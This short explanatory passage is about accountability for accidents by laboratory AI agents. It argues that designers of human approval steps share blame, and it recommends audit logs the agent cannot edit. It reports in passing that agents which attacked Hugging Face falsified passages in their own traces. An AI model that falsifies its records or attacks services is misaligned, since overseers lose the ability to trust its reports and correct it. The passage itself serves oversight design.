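Blaming the supervisor who clicked "approve" would often be unfair. If the plan didn't mention the bleach, or the request was the fiftieth that day, the supervisor had little chance of preventing the accident. The people who designed the approval step should share the blame.

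Investigators would also need to know what the agent did, what it had read and what the supervisor saw. Tang and colleagues recommend detailed logs that auditors can review. The laboratory should keep the logs where the agent can't edit them, because METR found falsified passages in the traces of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
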